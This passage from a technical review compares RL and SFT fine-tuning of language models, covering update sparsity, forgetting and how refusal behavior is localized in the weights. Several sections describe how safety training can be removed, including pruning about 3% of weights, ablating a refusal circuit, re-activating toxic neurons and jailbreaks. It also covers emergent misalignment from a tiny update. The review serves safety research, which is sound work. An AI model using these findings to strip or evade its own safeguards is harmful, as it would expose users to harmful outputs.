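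In the RL updates, the strongest 1% of directions accounted for 78% to 89% of the update's overall size, so keeping the top 10% keeps most of the change. Many of the other directions contribute little, which explains how rank-one training can work even though ordinary RL updates have nearly full rank. The part that is kept is still spread across nearly every weight in the matrix, so this result doesn't identify a small set of weights to remove.

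Similar experiments on supervised updates began earlier. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) searched for a small set of fine-tuned weights responsible for a skill. Copying, or "grafting", these weights into the pretrained model recovered most of the skill. A task could therefore need only a very small part of an update, even if the update was dense.

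The selection may not even need to be careful. Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced DARE, which discards most of a fine-tuning update at random and enlarges the rest. If $p$ is the share of changes to discard, each change $\delta_i$ becomes

$$\tilde{\delta}_i = \frac{m_i\,\delta_i}{1-p},$$

where $m_i$ is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise. Discarding 90% of the changes, for example, makes the surviving ones ten times as large. The average effect on each layer's output stays the same, and the errors partly cancel. If 4,096 equal changes all push an output in the same direction, discarding 90% of them typically introduces an error of about 5% of their total effect. If the changes mostly oppose one another, the error can be larger than the effect itself.

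DARE largely preserved the abilities of several supervised models, as long as the original weight changes were small. Because it kept a random selection of those changes, its success is strong evidence that the abilities didn't depend on particular positions. The same test on an RL update would help supply the control missing from the retraining experiment. If random tenths of the visible changes, suitably scaled up, worked as well as the full set, it would be hard to call the full set a special subnetwork.

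### Compressing a supervised behavior

DARE and grafting mostly concern ordinary task skills, but a safety behavior learned through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also fit into a sparser update. In *Crafting Reversible SFT Behaviors in Large Language Models*, Lin, He and colleagues (2026) trained four chat models by SFT to decline harmful requests. They then added a switch for every row and column of the weight changes. A change remains only if both its switches are on, so turning off half the rows and half the columns removes three quarters of the changes.

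Further training turned off as many switches as possible and adjusted the remaining changes, while keeping the loss on the original task below a limit. Lin and colleagues call the result a sparse carrier. The table shows how often each model declined harmful requests.

| Model | Share of the update removed | Declined before SFT | Declined after SFT | Declined after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
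| Qwen3-0.6B | 74.5% | 32.0% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 81.4% | 47.5% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.3% | 25.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.4% | 76.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

These shares are well within the range of sparsity found in released RL models. A dense SFT update is therefore poor evidence that the behavior needs a dense update. The Vicuna result is weaker than it looks because that model already declined most harmful requests before SFT.

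Compression may also remove some side effects. Supervised training lowered Mistral's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 59.8% to 50.1%. Compression raised it to 57.0% and left refusals almost unchanged. Much of the original update may have damaged other abilities without helping the model decline harmful requests.

Lin and colleagues adjusted the weight changes in the carrier rather than simply selecting them from the finished update. In a separate comparison, adjusting both the remaining changes and the switches gave 2.4 to 2.9 times the sparsity of adjusting the switches alone. They therefore found that a compact version of the behavior can exist, but not that ordinary SFT had stored the behavior compactly. They also call the carrier necessary for the behavior "by construction", which is true only because the carrier contains every remaining difference from the original model,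 so deleting it restores that model.

When the same models learned to write in a Shakespearean style, compression removed only 30% to 55% of the update and still lost much of the style. The kind of behavior can therefore matter as much as the training method. Lin and colleagues suggest trying compression on RL models but didn't test it, so their work doesn't show whether the same safety behavior would compress further after RL than after SFT.

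### Small updates with broad effects

A small update can have a broad effect. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers, such as harmful medical advice, begins to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced it by SFT with a single rank-one LoRA adapter.

A rank-one update can be written as $\Delta W = ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ are lists of numbers. For an input $x$, it changes the matrix's output by

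$$\Delta W x = (b^\top x)\,a.$$

The update always adds the same pattern $a$, scaled by how closely the input matches $b$. If many kinds of prompt match $b$, and later layers already respond to $a$ in ways that make answers more harmful, one small change can affect the model's answers on almost any subject. In that case, most of the computation that produces the behavior uses weights that training did not change.

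## Experiments on generalization and forgetting

The number of changed weights is therefore a poor guide to how far the effects of training reach. Behavioral tests measure this more directly. Some test generalization, which is whether a model can handle new variants of the task it trained on. Others test forgetting, which is the loss of abilities it already had. RL often does better than SFT on both, but the two need separate explanations because a model can master new variants of a card game while getting worse at writing code.

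### New variants of the trained task

The best-known comparison is *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned an 11-billion-weight Llama model that handles text and images on two tasks. In GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must combine their values to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In V-IRL, a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "slightly left". The prompt always stated the current rules.

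Two further tests changed the images instead of the rules. One switched the cards from black suits to red, and the other moved the navigation task from New York to cities around the world. SFT and RL started from the same checkpoint, which had already had some SFT, and they used equal compute in the rule tests.

| Test | Before | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
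| Cards as images, new values | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards as images, red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. When the rules changed, most of the gap between the two methods came from SFT's losses. In text navigation, for example, RL gained 11 points while SFT lost almost 80. RL's gains on the card game depended on a checker that reported errors and let the model try again. RL improved the score on the new card values by 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 with one round.

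### Why SFT failed, and when it doesn't

A model trained by SFT can fail such tests even when it has learned the task. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. They then built a fake Sokoban test that gave the moves new names in the prompt but accepted only the old names as correct. A Qwen model trained by SFT scored 93% on this test and 0% on the real tests with new names. It could solve the puzzles but ignored the instructions, probably because the instructions had never varied during training.

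The remedy was to replace the names of the moves with random words in each training example and explain those words in the prompt. Training on written-out reasoning helped with other kinds of variation. The table shows the Qwen model's results.

| Training | Sokoban, new names (three tests) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0% | 19% | 6% |
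| SFT with varied prompts | 84% to 92% | 9% | 7% |
| SFT with reasoning | 22% to 80% | 28% | 86% |
| SFT with both | 98% to 100% (97% with letters) | 40% | 89% |
| RL | 55% to 76% | 10% | 80% |

Varied prompts barely helped on the card rule that Chu and colleagues had tested, where the new values also introduced numbers above 10. Reasoning examples helped much more, but they came from another model that RL had already trained on the same task. These results show that SFT can pass on behavior that generalizes, but not that it would have found such behavior without RL. The fairest comparison is probably between RL and SFT that uses reasoning examples but not varied prompts, and neither does better on every test.

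The length of training can also affect how well SFT appears to generalize. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long, checked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little elsewhere. After eight passes, its programming score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% and its graduate-level science score from 44.1% to 63.3%. Several scores fell before they recovered, so a short run can make SFT look worse than it is.

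The quality of the solutions also mattered, as training on short human-written solutions to the same problems lowered the programming score to 20.4%. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 reached a lower training loss than SFT on reasoning from gpt-oss-120b, but produced models that generalized worse. Filtering out solutions that often branched in new directions helped. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also proposes filtering SFT data, but for models that handle images.

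Ren and colleagues found that SFT outperformed GRPO on five reasoning tests when both used the same model, questions and number of updates. They don't claim that SFT is better in general, since the total computation differed and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. A model with 1.7 billion weights gained little or got worse after SFT on the same data.

Sparsity seems unlikely to explain these results. Lin and colleagues kept the loss and learning rate the same, yet success with new names rose from 0% to around 90% when they varied the prompts. Ren and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005, ten times the median for published SFT models, so very few weights probably kept their stored values over 640 steps. More training passes would, if anything, have changed more weights, yet the model generalized better after them.

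To keep the model near its starting point, Lin and colleagues also penalized either the distance its weights moved or its KL divergence from the original model. This worked better than SFT on answers alone but less well than varying the prompts, and it could slightly hurt performance on harder puzzles. Large weight changes may therefore contribute to poor generalization, but the training data seems to matter more.

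### Keeping old abilities

RL's advantage in avoiding forgetting seems more robust. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools. They also trained a robot model with 7 billion weights to pick up a can. To measure forgetting, they gave the language models six unrelated tests, including ones on general knowledge, following instructions and programming, and tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

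A model that learns less of the new task may also forget less, so comparing a single RL run with a single SFT run could mislead. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each method achieved. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the old ones. SFT reached similar scores only by losing old abilities, most sharply in mathematics. Larger SFT models, with 7 and 14 billion weights, showed the same trade-off in chemistry.

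In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found much the same with four Llama and Qwen models. They trained the models on instruction following, general knowledge and Countdown, an arithmetic game, then tested them on the abilities they hadn't trained, as well as on mathematics and two safety data sets. The answers used for SFT came from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the others, in percentage points, where a negative loss is an improvement.

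| Model and trained task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
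| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

REINFORCE is a simpler RL method that uses the reward directly, without GRPO's comparison between answers. In most cases, models trained with either RL method forgot far less than models trained with SFT. Lowering SFT's learning rate also reduced forgetting, but then the model couldn't reach the same score on the new task, even with more training.

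### The forgetting law

Shenfeld and colleagues looked for something that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. Their answer is the average KL divergence from the original model $\pi_0$ to the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big].$$

This is convenient because it requires no data from the old tasks, and a developer of a large model could never list them all.

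A toy version of the experiment used a small image network, so that many alternatives could be tested with little compute. The network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits by whether they were even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels were correct. Further training covered only the digits, and forgetting meant losing accuracy on the clothing. Each method produced about 500 models, including checkpoints saved partway through training.

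A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$) in the toy task and 71% in the language models. Three measures of the size of the weight changes accounted for much less in the toy task ($R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.58), as did changes in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55).

These figures are good evidence that how far the weights move predicts forgetting poorly, at least in a small network. They're weaker evidence about sparsity, for which Shenfeld and colleagues give no $R^2$. Training in 32-bit had removed the sparsity without affecting performance, and when every update changes nearly every weight, sparsity varies too little to correlate with forgetting.

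### SFT that forgets less than RL

If KL divergence matters more than the training method, SFT should cause very little forgetting when its labels require as little change as possible. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues could calculate such labels exactly by dropping the wrong labels and rescaling the rest, the same calculation that gives the nearest successful policy.

Suppose that, for an image of a 4, the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The ideal labeling would then use each even digit a fifth of the time. One of the ordinary SFT runs instead used 0 as the label for every image of an even digit, so the network had to unlearn four answers that were already correct.

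SFT on the ideal labels forgot less than RL did. In another toy run, SFT on labels produced by an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The SFT loss therefore does not cause the forgetting in this task. But nobody can calculate these ideal labels for a realistic language task, which has far too many possible answers.

### Fresh answers or negative examples?

RL might cause less forgetting because it trains on the model's own current answers (on-policy data), or because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), by Lai, Zhao and colleagues, offers an alternative to the on-policy explanation. Shenfeld and colleagues describe that alternative as learning from negative examples, while Chen and colleagues describe it as the way one RL method calculates advantages.

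The chemistry runs by Shenfeld and colleagues help to separate the two possibilities, because they cover all four combinations:

| | Learns from wrong answers | Learns only from correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own current answers | GRPO | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

The two RL methods kept old abilities better than the two methods that trained on fixed answers. Removing negative examples from RL made little difference, and adding them to training on fixed answers didn't help much.

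The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues also support this, since a wrong answer with a reward of 0 adds nothing to the basic update. But they are harder to interpret because REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, which makes forgetting easier to avoid. On instruction following, REINFORCE also forgot more than GRPO, so GRPO's advantage calculation, which includes negative examples, may help there. A KL penalty usually made little difference to GRPO, except in the Llama models trained to follow instructions.

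The model's own answers also have to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had generated before training began, and the model still forgot badly. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least about as well as with ordinary SFT. This may be because repeated training on a fixed set pushes the model toward those particular answers, while new samples keep reflecting what it currently tends to produce.

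Chen and colleagues use a simulation to explain why RL forgets less than SFT. The simulation represents old and new abilities as separate peaks in a probability distribution. SFT pulls probability away from the old peak to cover the new data, whereas RL can move the new peak and leave the old one nearly intact. In a version with only one peak, however, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL also began to forget in the two-peak version when the new task was far from the model's starting point.

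*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a related result, that for mixtures of this kind the best solution to the RL objective keeps the right amount of probability on the old peak. However, the proof assumes a target distribution that already includes that peak. An ordinary reward for solving mathematics problems doesn't specify how the model should answer other questions, so the theorem gives less assurance against forgetting in practice.

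### Where the law breaks down

KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting better within a single task than across different tasks. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 across 18 runs with two small models. This understates the relationship, because the runs cover three tasks with very different typical divergences. When calculated from the same figures for each task separately, with six runs per task, the correlation is about 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both general knowledge and Countdown.

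Most of that correlation comes from the large difference between RL and SFT. Chen and colleagues also compared SFT on the original model's own answers with SFT on a larger model's answers. The version with the larger KL divergence forgot more in only two of six cases. In these experiments, KL divergence therefore separates RL from SFT well but is little help in choosing between two kinds of SFT.

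*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the law while teaching models new facts. Larger divergence correlated with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less on another. These correlations may be noisy because each is based on only six results, but they make it doubtful that the law holds everywhere.

A likely weakness of the law is that it measures change on the new task, while forgetting happens on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that limiting KL divergence on the old task limits how much performance on that task can fall. Limiting it on the new task gives the same protection only if the data for the two tasks are similar enough. A small change in a model's answers to mathematics problems may therefore be a poor predictor of how it now answers harmful requests.

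### SFT and RL for safety

Safety training should teach a model to decline many kinds of harmful request without making it worse at other tasks. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared SFT and RL on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The SFT runs used three sets of safety examples. The RL runs used the prompts from one of these sets, STAR-1, and a separate reward model scored the answers.

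In the table, AttaQ measures how harmless a model's answers to adversarial questions are, and AIR-Bench measures how often the model declines risky requests. Both scores range from 0 to 1. The last column averages the published scores on four math and science tests.

| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Average reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5 |
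| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5 |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7 |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9 |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7 |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1 |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5 |

RL gave the highest safety scores and the highest average reasoning scores, but SFT on STAR-1 came close. The choice of SFT data mattered more than the choice between RL and the best SFT run. SFT on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B much less safe, and SFT on R2D-R1 lowered its reasoning score by almost 8 points. On graduate-level science questions, however, Qwen3-8B scored 59.5% before either kind of training, 58.3% after RL and 59.8% after SFT on STAR-1.

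SFT also seemed to work better on familiar examples. STAR-1 contains reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, and training on it raised the AttaQ score of a model derived from DeepSeek-R1 by 0.39. A Granite model not derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained only 0.02, although it had less room to improve. Before training, the STAR-1 text was also more predictable to the DeepSeek-derived model. These results fit evidence from other tasks that the source of the training answers matters, but two models are too few to confirm it.

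Jia and colleagues also measured how uncertain the models were about the next token at words such as "wait" and "but", where reasoning often changes direction. RL reduced this uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.09 bits on harmful prompts, but only from 3.12 to 3.00 bits on mathematics problems. SFT reduced it to 0.12 bits on harmful prompts and 2.73 bits on mathematics problems. RL's effect was somewhat more selective to harmful prompts, but these measurements describe the models' outputs and don't identify which weights are responsible.

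The safety advantage of RL is plausible but modest when SFT has good data. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and the tests didn't include attacks tailored to break their safety training. RL also used feedback from a strong reward model and SFT didn't, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on the model's own answers.

### Does sparsity explain any of this?

These experiments do not show that the number of changed weights explains generalization or forgetting. SFT can generalize well with varied prompts, good reasoning examples and longer training, and there is no sign that these make its updates sparse. There is much better evidence that forgetting depends on the freshness of the answers than on the number of changed weights.

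Mukherjee and colleagues could still be right that models with sparser updates tend to forget less. Lower learning rates reduce forgetting in SFT and also leave more BF16 weights unchanged. Sparser updates and less forgetting would therefore be correlated across many published models even if sparsity did not itself reduce forgetting.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own filtered answers can leave most weights unchanged. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models forgot badly after SFT on such answers when the answers came only from the original model. The two studies used different models and settings, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a good reason not to treat a sparse update as a sign that old abilities survived.

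A direct test would compare runs that reach the same score and KL divergence but change very different numbers of weights. Plain gradient descent and AdamW would be a good pair to start with, because their sparsity differed so much in RL at similar scores. If both forgot equally little, there would be no reason left to think sparsity explains why RL preserves old abilities.

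## Experiments that locate safety behavior in the weights

To find the weights that make a model decline harmful requests, researchers have to remove, restore or transplant parts of the network and see how its behavior changes. Several teams have done this, mostly on models that learned safety from SFT, DPO or a developer's mixture of methods. Their results are good evidence about whether researchers can localize safety behavior at all, but only indirect evidence about RL.

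### Small safety-critical regions in Llama 2

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential early result on the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion weights. The paper describes the models' safety training only as extensive. Meta, the developer, used both SFT and RL, so the result can't be attributed to either method alone.

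"Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications" estimated how much each weight mattered for declining harmful requests and for following ordinary instructions, then looked for weights that mattered only for the first. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model made it comply with nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. Its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% originally. A second method looked for directions in each weight matrix instead of single weights, and removing about 2.5% of them was enough to have a similar effect.

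The 3% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the six tests offer two choices and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. When accuracy fell from 58% to 50%, the model therefore lost around 40% of its margin over guessing. Wei and colleagues also counted any answer without typical refusal phrases as compliance, and a damaged model could produce such answers without being helpful. Removing directions gave a more convincing result. One such removal raised compliance with plain harmful requests from zero to 71% and left average accuracy at 58%.

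The weights most important for safety were also important for ordinary tasks. Removing them without sparing the ones needed for ordinary tasks cut accuracy to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing the single most important safety direction cut it to 38%. The 3% figure therefore excludes a large part of the safety weights that ordinary tasks also use. Safety and ordinary abilities overlapped less in the MLP matrices than in the attention matrices.

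For more than half of the model's attention heads, a simple classifier could tell whether an instruction was harmful with over 95% accuracy. But removing the highest-scoring heads separated safety from other abilities less well than removing the selected weights. Many parts of a model can apparently carry information about harm without having a special role in refusal, so finding that information is weaker evidence of where safety behavior is located.

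These regions belong to the finished model, and a weight can be critical for safety even if safety training never changed it. The 3% therefore can't be compared directly with the share of weights that RL changes.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what training changed. They used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, less toxic. On prompts chosen to provoke insults, its toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1. Avoiding toxic text is a simpler behavior than declining a request, because the model only continues text.

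The output of an MLP layer is a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i(x)\, v_i.$$

Neuron $i$ adds a fixed vector $v_i$, scaled by its activation $m_i(x)$, which depends on the input $x$. In some neurons, $v_i$ makes insults more likely. DPO barely changed any weights in the network, including those of these toxic neurons. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the toxic neurons' inputs, which made these neurons activate less.

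Small changes can add up in this way because GPT-2's inactive neurons usually have slightly negative activations instead of zero. Suppose 4,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1, and training moves each one's output list by −0.001 in some direction. Together they contribute

$$4000 \times (-0.1) \times (-0.001) = 0.4$$

in the opposite direction, although no single change exceeds 0.001. A behavior produced like this depends on no particular weight.

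However, the toxic neurons were still there, and adjusting only seven of them brought the toxicity score back to 0.458. A behavior can therefore be spread widely through the network, as the one DPO taught was, and still be fragile because it depends on suppressing a small part of that network.

Lee and colleagues report that the weights before and after DPO had cosine similarities above 0.99. The update was therefore small, but not necessarily sparse. They hypothesize that DPO's pull toward the reference model keeps the changes small and scattered.

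*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a later study that Lee co-wrote, found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a little of DPO's effect on toxicity. The study applied the same kind of DPO training to GPT-2 medium, Gemma-2-2B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, then set selected neurons in each original model to their average post-DPO activations. Doing this to the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

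The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. A little over half of the neurons shifted in a direction that reduced toxicity, and the others shifted the opposite way. When Yang and colleagues transferred only the helpful shifts, they recovered about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma, and exceeded it in GPT-2 and Mistral. Exceeding DPO is unsurprising, since they left out the shifts that increased toxicity. The helpful shifts involve more than half of the neurons, so the effect is not well localized.

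### Updates that act mainly on unsafe requests

A safety update can be selective without being confined to a small set of weights. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) built an artificial language in which each instruction combines a task with an object, and the combination determines whether the instruction is safe. For example, "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". They trained small models to decline the unsafe combinations by SFT, by DPO or by unlearning, which also lowers the probability of unwanted answers. None of these methods samples new answers during training.

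In terms of its singular directions, an update $\Delta W$ has this effect on an input $x$:

$$\Delta W x = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i^\top x)\,u_i.$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is a singular value, and $v_i$ and $u_i$ are its input and output directions. Unsafe instructions matched the strongest input directions well, while safe ones hardly matched them. The original matrix barely used most of the output directions. As a result, the activations for safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters.

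An update of this kind could change most of the weights and still barely affect how the model responds to harmless requests. This selectivity seems to describe good safety training better than the number of changed weights does.

Supervised safety training produced the same pattern as DPO, but more weakly. It may therefore also tend to avoid a matrix's strongest directions, as Zhu and colleagues observed with RL.

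Jain and colleagues tested the update's causal role by multiplying it by different amounts. Scaling it beyond its trained size made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and preserved its performance on safe instructions. This is good evidence that the update as a whole produces the safety behavior, but it doesn't show which part of the update is responsible. Successful jailbreaks produced activations much like those of safe instructions, so the update had little effect on them.

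Comparisons between Llama base models and their chat versions gave similar results, but they are harder to interpret because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions.

### Transplants from safety-trained models

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) tested the weight changes directly by copying selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models that lacked the training. Copying a weight that training left unchanged has no effect, so any new refusals must come from weights that differ between the two models.

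Zong and colleagues' first pair of models was RealSafe-R1-7B, trained on about 15,000 safety examples, and the Qwen-based DeepSeek model it started from. The second pair included a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on a safety data set, whose name suggests supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They don't describe either safety-trained model as trained with RL.

They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model declined and its counterpart answered, so copying every weight would score 100%. They chose harmless prompts in a similar way, to reveal unnecessary refusals. The table shows the largest test, which used 100 prompts of each kind on the first pair of models.

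| Weights copied | Harmful prompts declined | Harmless prompts declined |
|---|---|---|
| All attention matrices | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP matrices | 61 | 33 |
| First half of the layers | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the layers | 44 | 7 |
| MLP matrices in layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |

Copying MLP weights clearly transferred more refusals than copying attention weights, but the models also have many more MLP weights. In the Qwen-based model, the MLP matrices contain about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices and transferred 7.6 times as many refusals, so the effect per weight copied was almost the same. The Llama pair gives better evidence that MLP weights play a special role. Its MLP matrices contain only about four times as many weights as its attention matrices, but on three sets of 30 prompts, MLP transplants produced 21, 4 and 17 refusals, while attention transplants produced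 5, 0 and 0.

The model refused at most 69 of the 100 harmful prompts across two separate tests, one with only the attention weights transplanted and one with only the MLP weights, so at least 31 prompts needed both. The MLP blocks also interfered with one another, since copying the best six of the seven gave 64 refusals and adding the last one reduced this to 61. Refusal therefore depends on combinations of weights, and it is misleading to give each block a fixed share of the credit.

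Zong and colleagues also searched for the most useful MLP blocks by adding one at a time. Layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches, three for each pair. In two of the searches, however, that block only tied for the most refusals and ranked first because it produced more safe answers of other kinds. In one of those two, no block produced any refusals. The evidence from the Llama pair is especially weak, because the top block produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals in 30 prompts.

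The middle of the network may still matter more for safety than the ends, but Cai and colleagues found the same emphasis on middle layers and MLP matrices for mathematical reasoning after RL. The pattern could therefore reflect where fine-tuning has useful effects in general, rather than a place reserved for safety.

### Refusal circuits in base models

Language models have some ability to decline requests before safety training begins. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) examined models that had received only pretraining. Llama-3-8B declined 48% of the harmful queries in one data set, Qwen-2.5-7B declined 35%, and Mistral-7B declined 16%.

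To find the neurons responsible for refusals, the team froze each model's weights and trained an on-off switch for every MLP neuron. They call the selected neurons, which made up less than 1% of the total, a refusal circuit. Removing this circuit raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered on another test from 33–48% to 88–91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the selected neurons help cause the refusals.

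With all MLP neurons outside the circuit turned off, the model refused every harmful query. This result is less informative, because a circuit that made the model refuse every query, harmful or harmless, would also score 100%. It shows that a few neurons can produce the words of a refusal, which is easier than recognizing when to refuse.

The circuit also isn't unique. Yu and colleagues ran the search several times on the same model, and the circuits had an average Jaccard overlap of only 0.26. If the circuits were equally large, two of them shared about 41% of their neurons on average. That is far above chance for such small sets, but there's still no single list of safety neurons to compare with an RL update.

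They then confined safety training to one of these circuits and compared it with LoRA training across the model and with updates to a random set of equal size. They ran this experiment on the instruction-tuned version of Mistral, using both SFT and DPO. The table shows the share of harmful HarmBench requests that each model still answered.

| Model and method | Before | LoRA | Random set | Refusal circuit |
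|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 50.3% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 50.3% | 17.0% | 6.9% | 0.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SFT | 34.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 34.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 39.6% | 0.6% | 9.4% | 2.5% |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 39.6% | 16.4% | 37.7% | 7.6% |

This experiment includes the random control that Mukherjee and colleagues' retraining experiment lacked, and location seems to matter. Across four seeds per model, the models answered 5% to 11% of the harmful requests after training the circuit, compared with 13% to 20% after training random sets of neurons. But the random sets still achieved 63% to 79% of the circuit's improvement, so most of the benefit didn't require finding the right neurons.

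Restricting the update also reduced needless refusals. In one test, the Llama model refused 18.8% of harmless prompts after SFT with LoRA, 2.8% when SFT updated only a random set, and 1.6% when it updated only the circuit. Part of this reduction came from a weaker safety effect. The circuit-trained model answered 62.0% of the harmful prompts in the same test, barely below the 64.5% before training.

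Like the sparse carriers that Lin and colleagues made from SFT updates, these models show that a small set of weight changes can be enough. They don't show which weights unrestricted training would have changed, and none of the runs used online RL.

### Matching an RL-trained model with few trained numbers

Training a small number of parameters can also produce strong safety behavior without RL. In *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's activations as many separate features, to pick out features that differed between safe and unsafe answers. They initialized a LoRA adapter from the corresponding directions and trained it by SFT on 11,532 safety examples.

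On Gemma-2-2B, the method trained a number of parameters equal to 0.24% of the model's total. The resulting model gave safe answers 96.8% of the time, compared with 94.6% for Google's instruction-tuned model, which had also received RL. Full SFT reached 89.2%, and ordinary LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 87.6%, so the starting directions helped a lot.

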